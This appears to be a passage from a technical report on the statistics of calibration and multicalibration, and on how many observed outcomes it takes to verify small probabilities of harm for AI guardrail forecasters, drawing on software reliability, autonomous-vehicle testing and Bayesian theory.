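| Hazard | 0.10 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0490 |
| All | 0.10 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0032 |
| All | 0.80 | 500 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.0008 |
| Hazard | 0.76 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0002 |

The third correction partly undoes the first. The first moved the hazard group's forecasts to 0.80, the same forecast as the 400 questions whose frequency is 0.75. The third calibrates all 500 questions together, which lowers the hazard forecasts to 0.76. The fourth returns them to 0.80. The forecasts for the other 400 questions stay at 0.76, and their difference from the frequency of 0.75 is within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops. The Brier score has fallen from 0.154 to 0.101.

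Since corrections can interfere with each other, it is not obvious that the algorithm always stops. The proof uses the squared error. If a correction moves some forecasts by g, the squared error of each falls by

(Y − f)² − (Y − f − g)² = 2g(Y − f) − g².

The average of Y − f over these questions is g, the gap being corrected, so their squared error falls by an average of 2g² − g² = g². Every correction therefore lowers the overall squared error by g² times the share of questions it applies to. The algorithm skips small gaps and very small sets of questions, so each fall has a minimum size. The squared error cannot go below zero, so the corrections must end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, with levels spaced λ apart and groups that each make up at least a share γ of all questions, the number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α³λγ).

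The same argument shows that fairness to groups need not reduce accuracy here. The corrections can start from any existing model and do not increase its squared error, apart from a small allowance for the tolerance. A forecaster that always states the base rate would also fail the test if one group's frequency differed from the rest.

The algorithm has two practical difficulties, overfitting and the search in step 2. Overfitting is a risk because each correction changes which questions share a forecast. The algorithm therefore keeps running new checks on the same answers, and some of the gaps it finds will be due to chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with tools from differential privacy. The algorithm first submits its current forecast, and it receives a noisy version of the observed frequency only if the forecast is clearly off. The search may have to go through the groups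 one by one, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that searching faster is as hard as a well-known learning problem that has no efficient solution in general.

### How many answers multicalibration takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled how many answered questions it takes to learn a multicalibrated forecaster. It proves that an error of ε requires about 1/ε³ questions, and that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. Learning a forecaster that is calibrated only on average takes about 1/ε², because the forecaster can simply estimate the base rate and always state it.

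The lower bound comes from a hard case with about 1/ε different inputs, whose true probabilities rise step by step. A fairly small collection of groups is enough to force a multicalibrated forecaster to get nearly all of these probabilities right to within about ε. Measuring one probability that precisely takes about 1/ε² answers, so measuring about 1/ε of them takes about 1/ε³. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, the rate returns to 1/ε², because the overlapping groups divide the questions into a limited number of cells and the forecaster can state the observed frequency in each.

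The first method to reach 1/ε³ produced a forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly at random. That would be awkward in a guardrail, since a user whose request was blocked could resubmit it and might get a different forecast. Noarov and Roth showed that a forecaster without randomness can be learned from about (1/ε + log |C|)/ε² answers, where |C| is the number of groups. This is again about 1/ε³ unless the number of groups is enormous.

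A weaker guarantee requires fewer answers. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies forecasters that are calibrated overall and whose average forecast is right within each group, but that need not be calibrated at every forecast level within each group. This takes about 1/ε^2.5 answers if the forecaster may use randomness and somewhat more if it may not. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that forecasting k linked quantities, such as a mean and the spread around it, raises the number of answers needed to about 1/ε^(k+2) for k of 2 or more.

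| Guarantee | Answers needed | For ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on average | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Calibrated on average, with the right mean in each group | 1/ε^2.5 | 100,000 |
| Multicalibrated | 1/ε³ | 1 million |
| Multicalibrated, by the 2017 algorithm | 1/ε^7 | 100 trillion |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how fast the required sample size grows but are not recommended test sizes. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gets the exponent of 7 by converting a bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues stated for a different measure of error.

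*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that checking a forecaster someone else has trained, as an outside evaluator might, can be harder than training one. The number of answers needed is manageable and depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of questions that the groups in the collection can divide in every possible way. Estimating the multicalibration error to within ε takes at least about √d/ε² answers, and about (d + m)/ε² are enough for a forecaster that uses m different forecast values.

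The error is hard to compute because it adds up the sizes of the gaps at all forecast values, and each gap can be positive or negative. An efficient search can find the worst group for one pattern of signs, but m forecast values have 2^m patterns, or about 10^30 when m is 100. Okoroafor proves that for some collections, even a close approximation cannot be computed efficiently unless the problems in the class NP have efficient randomised algorithms, which is an open question. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring the swap error, a stricter quantity that uses the worst group for each forecast value separately. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a certificate could use an upper limit on either. But the known method for the swap error needs about m × d/ε² answers, which is 100 million when m and d are both 100 and ε is 0.01.

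### What the guarantee is worth for a rare group

The two generations of results weight groups differently, which is decisive for rare hazards. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure error relative to the size of each group, so a tolerance of 0.05 means 0.05 within every group, however small. To make this possible, they assume a minimum group mass γ, and their bound on the number of answers grows as γ shrinks. It grows like 1/γ for the weaker requirement that each group's average forecast is right, and like 1/γ^1.5 for full multicalibration.

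*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* averages the error over the whole query distribution and does not divide by the group mass, so its rates contain no γ. The same is true of the results by Okoroafor and by Lu, Noarov and Roth. As with the pooled ECE, a group with mass 0.0001 can add at most 0.0001 to the error, so a multicalibration error of 0.01 is compatible with any forecasts in such a group. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 within the group, ε would have to be 0.000005, which makes 1/ε³ equal to 8 × 10^15.

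Testing the rare group directly takes far fewer questions than sampling at random. With about 1,000 answers from the group, an observed frequency near one half is accurate to within 0.03 in 95% of samples. If the group makes up 0.0001 of all questions, a random sample needs 1,000 / 0.0001 = 10 million questions to contain that many members. A random sample of 10,000 questions would contain one member on average, and in 37% of cases none.

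The evaluator does not need outcomes for most of these 10 million questions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume that questions are easy to collect and outcomes are hard to obtain. If a program can recognise members of the group, the evaluator can search 10 million logged questions, keep the 1,000 that belong and find the outcomes of only those. Experts could also write questions about the hazard, although these may differ from the ones users ask. For harm, outcomes may be missing even when the guardrail releases an answer, because nobody knows what the user did with it. A thousand outcomes are also too few to check a probability near a blocking threshold of 0.001, since only about one would be a yes.

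Adding more groups requires far fewer additional answers than adding rarer ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds for any frequency, about 2,000 answers are enough to measure one group's frequency to within 0.03 with 95% confidence. For 95% confidence that the measurements for a million groups are all that accurate, each group needs about 9,700 answers. The same answer can count toward every group that contains its question. A collection of groups can therefore be very large, as long as none of the groups is very small.

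### Groups that someone can name

Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for groups in the collection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require that a computation can decide from the data about a case whether it belongs to a group. Without this requirement, the collection could include groups whose members no forecaster could have picked out beforehand, which is also why groups chosen by their outcomes were ruled out.

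The restriction is milder than it sounds, because a collection can contain groups that nobody has thought of individually. Suppose a program records 100 yes-or-no features of each question, such as whether it mentions a pathogen, asks for quantities or is about a future event. The combinations of any four of these features, each present or absent, define about 63 million groups. One group might be questions that mention a pathogen, ask for quantities, concern an aerosol and do not come from a hospital. An evaluator can require calibration in every group without considering each one separately.

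The features may still fail to capture a new kind of hazard, so that questions about it fall in the same groups as harmless questions. Or the right group may exist but be too rare to collect enough examples. If four features each occur independently in 5% of questions, about 6 in a million questions have all four, so collecting 1,000 examples would take about 160 million random questions.

Calibration across a rich collection of groups also gives some protection when the mix of questions changes. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2022 and called it universal adaptability. They considered the problem of applying results from a study of one population to others. The usual method reweights the study data to resemble each new population. A multicalibrated forecaster can do almost as well, even when the new population isn't known in advance.

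This follows from treating groups as weights. Let r(x) be how many times more common question x is in the new mix than in the old one. The average error in the new mix is then

E_new[Y − f(X)] = E_old[r(X) × (Y − f(X))].

Here r(x) is the frequency of question x in the new mix divided by its frequency in the old one. If r never exceeds B, and the collection of weights includes r(x)/B, then an error of at most ε for these weights in the old mix becomes at most B × ε in the new one. The same holds for the calibration error if the forecaster is multicalibrated for these weights. For example, if hazard questions rise from 1% to 5% of the total, B is 5, and an ε of 0.01 limits the average error in the new mix to 0.05.

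The protection is weak for large shifts. If hazard questions rise from 0.01% to half of the total, B is 5,000 and the bound is useless unless ε is tiny. For questions that had no chance of appearing in the old mix, r is infinite and there is no bound. Even when the bound is small, it applies to averages over the new mix, not to each question. The result also assumes that the true probability for each question stays the same and only the mix changes.

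### Whether it helps in practice

Experiments suggest that multicalibration helps models that start out badly calibrated but does little for many others. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Hansen and colleagues that found limited benefits from correcting models of tabular data, such as census records, so it also tests its method on images and text. Its tasks include predicting a person's age from a photograph and deciding whether a skin lesion is a common mole. For the census tasks, it defines about 50 groups.

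There is a theoretical reason to expect only small gains from correcting the calibration of well-trained networks. Correcting a miscalibrated group always lowers the squared error. So, except at a limited number of sizes, a network with the lowest possible squared error for its size cannot have large calibration gaps that a slightly larger network could easily correct. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves this for groups that smaller networks can recognise. The theorem applies to the best network of each size, which training may not find. Training is also most likely to leave a rare group uncorrected, because such a group hardly affects the average loss.

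The newest experiments, in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), tested models trained on incomplete or indirect ("weak") labels. They covered six kinds of model on four tabular data sets, as well as a classifier of celebrity photographs and a classifier of online comments. Models trained on weak labels were less well calibrated within groups than models trained on full labels, and corrections that used only weak labels were especially useful for them. This is relevant to guardrails because their developers will often have an expert's opinion on whether an answer is dangerous but no record of what happened.

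Groups are harder to define for language models than for census records, which come with ages and occupations. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso and colleagues (2024) formed groups by clustering questions according to a network's numerical representations of them, and by having the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Multicalibrating the confidence scores over these groups improved calibration and accuracy on several question-answering data sets, though the researchers had to modify the algorithm to reduce overfitting. Both methods rely on a model to sort the questions, so a hazardous question may be grouped with harmless ones if the model fails to detect the hazard.

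## How many answered questions does it take to check a small probability?

Suppose an evaluator has defined a group of questions and can tell which questions belong to it. If the forecaster gives each one a 0.001 risk of harm, it takes about 540 answers to detect that the true risk is ten times as high. It takes about 3,000 answers, with no harm in any of the cases, to support the 0.001 figure itself. Both numbers apply when the outcomes are known, independent and unaffected by the forecast, but questions about serious harm often meet none of these conditions.

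### The rule of three

Suppose none of n released answers caused harm. If each had the same risk p and the outcomes were independent, the chance of such a clean record was (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

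Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the rule of three in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were reporting series of operations without any deaths. By this rule, fifty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of almost 6%.

By the same rule, it takes about 3,000 harmless answers to support the claim that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to support the claim that it is below 1 in a million. One harmful answer raises the first number to about 4,700. If the risk differs from question to question, the bound still holds for the average risk, but not for each question.

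The test is also hard to pass. A system with a risk of exactly 0.001 has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without harm. A system would need a risk of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance, so the test is practical only for systems much safer than it is meant to show.

### Detecting a tenfold error

Catching a large error takes fewer answers. Suppose the forecaster states a probability of 0.001 for every question in the group, and the evaluator wants to know whether the true risk is 0.01. The evaluator will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if 0.001 is right, and wants at least a 90% chance of an alarm if the risk is 0.01. Among 540 answers, we would expect 0.54 harmful ones if the risk is 0.001 and 5.4 if it is 0.01.

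| Harmful answers that trigger the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the risk is 0.001 | Chance of an alarm if the risk is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 42% | 99.6% |
| 2 or more | 10% | 97% |
| 3 or more | 1.8% | 91% |
| 4 or more | 0.2% | 79% |

Only the rule "3 or more" meets both requirements, and no rule does so with fewer than 531 answers. A guardrail's evaluator might not accept missing one dangerous forecaster in ten, and a 99% chance of detection takes about 1,000 answers. Smaller errors take many more answers to detect. If the true risk is 0.002 instead of 0.01, meeting the original requirements takes about 12,400.

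A check that raises no alarm doesn't show that the stated risk of 0.001 is right. Even if none of the 540 answers causes harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0056, more than five times the stated risk. All 540 questions must also come from the group, so if the group is rare, random sampling has to draw far more than 540 questions to find enough of them.

### How little the scores react

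An evaluator who looks at average scores instead of counting harmful answers could easily miss the tenfold error. As the 1% example showed, it raises the expected Brier score by less than 1% and the expected logarithmic score by 25%. Per question, the Brier score rises by 0.000081 and the logarithmic score by

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

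A forecaster that gives a fair coin a 0.509 chance of landing heads also loses 0.000081 on the Brier score, because the loss depends only on the difference of 0.009 between the stated and true probabilities. A developer who trains a model on this score therefore rewards it equally for correcting either mistake. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the mistake about the risk is 87 times the penalty for the mistake about the coin, which is 0.00016 nats.

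| Stated risk | True risk | Rise in Brier score | Rise in logarithmic score | Answers needed to detect the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000081 | 0.014 | 540 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 | 5,400 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000000000081 | 0.000014 | 540,000 |

The rise in the logarithmic score shrinks in proportion to the true risk, and the rise in the Brier score shrinks with its square.

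Both scores still work if the evaluator applies them to the group alone and has a rival forecast to compare. Over the 540 questions, a constant forecast of 0.01 gets a better Brier score than 0.001 if more than 0.55% of the answers are harmful, and a better logarithmic score if more than 0.39% are. Both limits mean three or more harmful answers, so both comparisons give the same result as the alarm. In an average over a test of 100,000 questions, forecasting 0.001 for these 540 when the true rate is 0.01 would raise the Brier score by only 0.00000044.

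### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Safety engineers ran into this arithmetic decades ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test tells an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without failure, the observer should give the software a probability of

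t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failure. The chance of lasting as long again is therefore 50%. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion such hours, which is about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years of testing, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Correcting faults along the way does not help enough. They extrapolated from an experiment in which testers removed a program's faults one by one, and estimated that the last fault that had to be removed to meet the target would take about 340,000 years to appear.

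Some systems can be tested much faster. If a system gets only one input a month in real use but can process each in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the same test takes 16 days. A guardrail has some of this advantage because a computer can produce a million forecasts quickly, but someone also has to find out whether each forecast event happened. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the test itself, including the "oracle" used to decide whether an output is correct. For small risks, the oracle has to be extremely accurate. If labellers wrongly call one harmless answer in 10,000 harmful, they will report about 100 false cases of harm in a million harmless answers.

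The best-known modern calculation is about self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and assumes a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
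| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% below that of human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 500 years |

The first row comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. The second row uses a different rule, that measuring any rare event's frequency to within 20% takes about 96 occurrences. For a risk of 0.001, that means about 96,000 answered questions. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the test in the first row would take only two months for injuries.

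In a mailing-list discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini says the conclusion is right if accident-free driving is the only evidence, and points out that the calculation assumes the car and its use do not change. But developers keep changing their software. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failure would give high confidence that it had not. A developer who retrains a forecaster has the same problem, because the old test record may not apply to the retrained version.

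### What prior evidence can add

These figures are less discouraging if there is other evidence of safety. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might reasonably expect the new one to be similar. With a prior centred on 0.15% and 95% of its weight below 0.75%, the upper bound falls to 0.11%.

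The same data give a bound sixteen times lower. Winkler and colleagues also show that priors meant to be neutral give different bounds. A uniform prior gives 1.8%, while others that statisticians use give much lower bounds, some arbitrarily close to zero. The researchers conclude that people should state what they know instead of looking for a neutral prior.

Safety engineers have developed a more cautious approach called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor doesn't need a complete prior, only a limited claim such as "I am 90% sure that the risk is at most 0.0001." The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits the claim. If the aim is to show that the risk is at most 0.001, this prior puts 90% of its weight at 0.0001 and the other 10% just above 0.001. After n harmless answers, the odds that the risk is low enough are

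(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.999)^n.

An assessor who starts out more confident reaches 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1) after about 830 answers instead of 3,000. One who starts out only 50% sure needs about 3,300, so a weak prior claim doesn't reduce the number of answers needed.

Prior confidence also reduces the number of answers too little to make very low risks practical to check. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the risk is at most 1 in 10 million still needs about 830,000 harmless answers to become 95% sure that it is at most 1 in a million. With only 1,000 harmless answers, the assessor would have to be 94.996% sure beforehand to end up 95% sure. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded in 1993 that a thousand-hour software test can support a median time to failure of a million hours only for someone who essentially believed that figure already.

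The prior claim then needs support, which could come from the record of earlier products built in the same way. If an assessor starts from ignorance and all n earlier products succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The assessor would therefore need eight successes to be 90% sure. In the example above, each of the eight would need a risk of at most 0.0001, and showing that for just one of them by testing alone would take 30,000 harmless answers. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

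*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars and finds that limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. It also warns that naive attempts to be conservative can produce overconfidence. In a real case described by Winkler and colleagues, a newborn girl was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The "cautious" upper bound on the false positive rate, 3/13,000, implies a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate implies 5.3%. A guardrail that measures how much answering raises the risk could go wrong in the same way. If a cautious designer overstates the risk of staying silent, answering will seem to add less risk than it does.

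Developers can also use the method to gather evidence during deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as the record of safe operation grows. This limits the damage while confidence is low, but it depends on the developer noticing failures when they happen.

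### Outcomes that are missing, linked or prevented

Harm from an AI's answer may come to light years later or never. Suppose evaluators learn of only one in five harmful cases by the time they review the record. If they know of no harm from 3,000 answers, the upper bound on the rate of harm they would have noticed is 0.001, but the bound on the rate of all harm is 0.005. Calculating the second bound requires knowing the fraction of harmful cases that come to light, which is hard to estimate when the evaluators have seen none. Waiting helps if the harm is delayed, but the developer may have replaced the model by then.

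Outcomes can also depend on one another. Five hundred requests for variants of the same recipe might all be harmless because the recipe doesn't work, which makes them closer to one observation than to five hundred. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat two quantities as unknown: the probability that a run of the software fails, and the probability that the next run fails when the last one did. Call the second quantity L. If a run depends only on the one before it, the chance of n runs without failure is approximately e^(−np(1 − L)), and the rule of three becomes

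p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − L)).

When L is 0.9, failures come in streaks of ten on average, and it takes 30,000 runs without failure to support a claimed risk of 0.001. The assessor can't estimate L from a record with no failures, so the estimate has to come from another source.

Dependence also weakens the case for using several systems to check one another. If two guardrails each miss one hazard in 1,000, together they miss one in a million only if their misses are independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain why independence is unlikely even for systems built by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one system misses is more likely to be a hard one, which the other may miss too.

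A forecast can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 dams a 30% chance of failing without repairs. Engineers respond with repairs that prevent nine out of ten failures, so about three dams fail instead of about 30. The forecaster then appears to have overestimated the risk by 27 percentage points. A forecast of 3% would have looked perfectly calibrated on the same outcomes, but if the engineers had believed it and repaired nothing, about 30 dams would have failed.

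A guardrail blocks the answers to which it assigns a high risk, so evaluators cannot see whether those answers would have caused harm. They can discover that it understated the risk of some answers it released, but not that it overstated the risk of those it blocked. Releasing a random sample of blocked answers would provide the missing data, but might cause harm. Asking the forecaster for two probabilities of harm, one if the answer is released and one if it is withheld, makes the question clearer, but evaluators still observe only one of the two outcomes in each case.

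### Judging forecasters by disasters

Lerch and colleagues use the name "forecaster's dilemma" for the problem in their simulation, described earlier, where judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes favoured the forecaster that exaggerated. Marketing researchers had used the same name for a different problem, forecasts that change outcomes. Lerch and colleagues also mention the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public, but an appeals court acquitted the scientists.

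*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* describes the incentive to predict high demand in a shop that reviews its forecasts only when the strawberries have sold out by midday. A forecaster who predicts a rush gets credit if it comes and faces no review if it doesn't.

Giving disasters extra weight, instead of ignoring everything else, causes the same problem in a milder form. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Suppose an evaluator counts each harmful case 99 times as heavily as a harmless one, to make up for its rarity. A forecaster that believes the risk is 0.01 then gets the best expected Brier score by stating

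(99 × 0.01) / (99 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 0.5.

If only harmful cases count, the best forecast is 1, whatever the forecaster believes.

Some weighted scores remain proper. One of them, for a quantity such as rainfall, adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will it exceed r?" over all high values of r, and does so for every day, including dry ones. In the simulation, this score was 0.018 for the best forecaster and 0.575 for the exaggerating one, so the ranking was right again. Yet when Lerch and colleagues used such scores to tell a correct forecast from a subtly wrong one, the scores generally did no better than the ordinary logarithmic score. Weighting changes how much each error counts, but it doesn't add extreme events to the data. The result also agrees with theory, because when one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods, and the logarithmic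 score does almost the same.

### Calibration in the tail

Forecasters of floods and storms face a version of the guardrail's problem, because most of their data come from ordinary days. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define calibration for the extreme outcomes alone. Let Y be the amount of rain and t a high threshold. As t rises, the forecasts have to meet two conditions:

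- **Occurrence:** the frequency with which Y exceeds t, divided by the average forecast probability of exceeding it, approaches 1.
- **Severity:** when Y does exceed t, the amount by which it does so follows the forecast distribution.

The occurrence condition uses a ratio, so unlike ECE it registers a tenfold error however small the probabilities are.

A forecaster can meet one condition and fail the other. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the forecaster uses the right mix of forecasts but assigns them to cases at random. In one version, the outcome exceeds 99 in 1% of cases, and the forecasts give this an average probability of exactly 1%. But half of the outcomes above 99 exceed it by at least 100, while a typical forecast puts the median excess at about 1. Someone planning for floods with these forecasts would expect the right number of floods but badly underestimate their size.

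Proper scores can't replace such a check because an error confined to sufficiently rare outcomes, like one confined to rare groups of questions, has almost no effect on an expected score. Allen and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. They also show that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem.

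Researchers have also begun to train models for this property, as in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025). The property is defined as a limit, but that paper notes that in practice an evaluator has to choose a finite threshold. If one outcome in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, 3,000 outcomes will include about three such cases, and the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the observed one to three times as high. Extreme value theory can extend the estimate by assuming that the tail has a regular shape, so that data on moderate floods can be used to estimate the frequency of severe ones. To use it for AI systems, an evaluator would have to measure harm on a scale and assume that small accidents and catastrophes lie on the same curve.

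## What does a calibration record say about questions unlike those tested?

A calibration record contains forecasts and answers only for the questions tested, so it supports conclusions about other kinds of questions only if some assumption links them to the tested ones. Evaluators can partly check some of these assumptions, but others rest only on the forecaster's own beliefs. Language models are often badly overconfident on very hard questions, although training and better reasoning have improved their calibration on some unfamiliar ones.

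### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a test contains no questions about a certain class of compounds, because chemists first made them after the test. The forecaster answers every question about these compounds with a 0.01 probability of harm. The true probability is 0.01 in world A and 0.5 in world B. The two worlds are the same for all other questions, so any given test record is as likely in world A as in world B, however long the test is.

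Suppose an evaluator wants to use the record to decide when to certify that "the forecasts for these compounds are within 0.1 of the true probabilities", and wants to issue a false certificate at most 5% of the time. The certificate is false in world B, so the evaluator's procedure can issue it in at most 5% of tests there. The records are the same in world A, so the procedure issues the certificate equally rarely there, even though it is true. Any procedure that meets the 5% limit in both worlds is therefore almost useless.

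The problem is almost as bad if the new kind of question is merely very rare. If it makes up 1 in 100,000 questions, a random test of 10,000 has a 90% chance of including none, and a safe procedure can issue the certificate in at most about 15% of tests in world A. Repeating the tested questions doesn't help here, though it could distinguish the earlier pair of worlds, with coin tosses in one and fixed answers in the other.

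Statisticians call this nonidentifiability. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives the example of a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one and may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Tossing the coin will reveal its bias but not its denomination. Someone who starts out 20% sure that the coin is a dime, and sees no connection between denomination and bias, will still be 20% sure after a million tosses.

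### Reweighting the test

One way to connect test results to deployment is to assume that each question keeps its true probability and only the mix of questions changes. An evaluator can then weight each test question by r(x), the ratio used earlier for multicalibration, which here is the question's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the test. The weighted average of the test errors estimates the average error in deployment, and applying the same weights within each bin gives an estimate of the ECE in deployment.

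The method needs overlap, which means that every kind of question in deployment must have had some chance of appearing in the test. Otherwise r(x) involves a division by zero. When the overlap is small, a few questions carry most of the weight and the estimate becomes noisy. If each outcome has a standard deviation of s around a correct forecast, the weighted average over n questions has a standard error of

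s × √( E_test[r(X)²] / n ).

The test is therefore worth only n / E_test[r(X)²] questions drawn from deployment itself.

Suppose hazard questions make up half of the questions in deployment but only a share m of the test. Each hazard question gets weight 0.5/m and each of the others gets 0.5/(1 − m), so E_test[r(X)²] is 0.25/m + 0.25/(1 − m). The table assumes 10,000 test questions and s = 0.4.

| Share of hazard questions in the test | Expected number | Weight of each | Equivalent number of deployment questions | Standard error |
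|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 396 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 500 | 40 | 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 5,000 | 4 | 0.2 |

In the last case, the test may well contain no hazard questions. Every question in it then has a weight of about 0.5, and the weighted average looks as precise as an ordinary one, although it contains no information about the hazard. The only warning is that the weights average 0.5 when they should average about 1.

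Capping the largest weights reduces the noise but changes what is being estimated. With a cap of 10 and a hazard share of 0.001, hazard questions would supply about 2% of the total weight instead of half. The evaluator also has to know r(x), which for questions in ordinary language means estimating how common each kind will be. As explained earlier, a multicalibrated forecaster can protect against some unpredicted shifts, but that protection also fails when r(x) is very large.

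### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian forecaster's prior already connects different kinds of questions, so the forecaster does not need a separate record for each kind. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that such a forecaster must be certain that it will be well calibrated in the long run.

The theorem is about a coherent forecaster, one whose forecasts all come from a single probability distribution Π over everything that might happen. Each day, the forecaster gives the probability of an event on the next day and then learns whether it happened. A tester selects some of the days by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome. Among the selected days up to day k, let o_k be the fraction on which the event happened and f_k the average forecast. If the number of selected days grows without limit, then

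o_k − f_k → 0, with Π-probability one.

A tester who selects the days with forecasts close to 30% is checking calibration in the usual sense. But the tester could also select every question unlike all earlier ones. If such questions keep arriving, the forecaster has to be certain it will be calibrated on those too.

According to Π, the forecaster's error each day, the outcome minus the forecast, has an expected value of zero whatever has happened before, like the winnings in a fair game. Dawid divides the error on the nth selected day by n and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds about 0.41, so a standard theorem implies that the sum converges to a finite value. This is possible only if the average of the errors goes to zero.

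Every probability in this argument is the forecaster's own. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, and will probably be wrong within days. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* makes the same point about a wider family of theorems on Bayesian learning. Those theorems rule out a Bayesian's doubts about its own learning, but they don't guarantee to anyone else that the learning will succeed, and someone deciding whether to trust a guardrail needs that guarantee.

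The forecaster also has to learn the outcomes. According to *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982), a coherent forecaster without this feedback expects to be calibrated on exchangeable events only if it regards them as independent. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails, and the forecaster must forecast 1,000 tosses in advance. The coherent forecast is 0.5 for each toss, but the frequency of heads will be close to 0.9 or 0.1, so the forecaster can be almost certain that its ECE will be about 0.4. With feedback, it would work out which way the coin is biased after a few tosses. A guardrail that rarely gets feedback on whether harm occurred is closer to the forecaster without feedback.

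### Is the certainty reasonable?

Dawid found the theorem troubling because real forecasters are often miscalibrated. A sensible forecaster would allow for this possibility, but a coherent one must give it a probability of zero. Suppose the temperature is higher than the forecaster's median on 80% of days over a long period. The forecaster already knew this record when it made its latest forecast, so using the record to correct that forecast would be inconsistent with Π. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own distribution as tentatively as they would a statistical system, and change or replace it when it is clearly miscalibrated, even though doing so is incoherent. He saw no such difficulty for an actual statistical system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because nobody regarded it as infallible.

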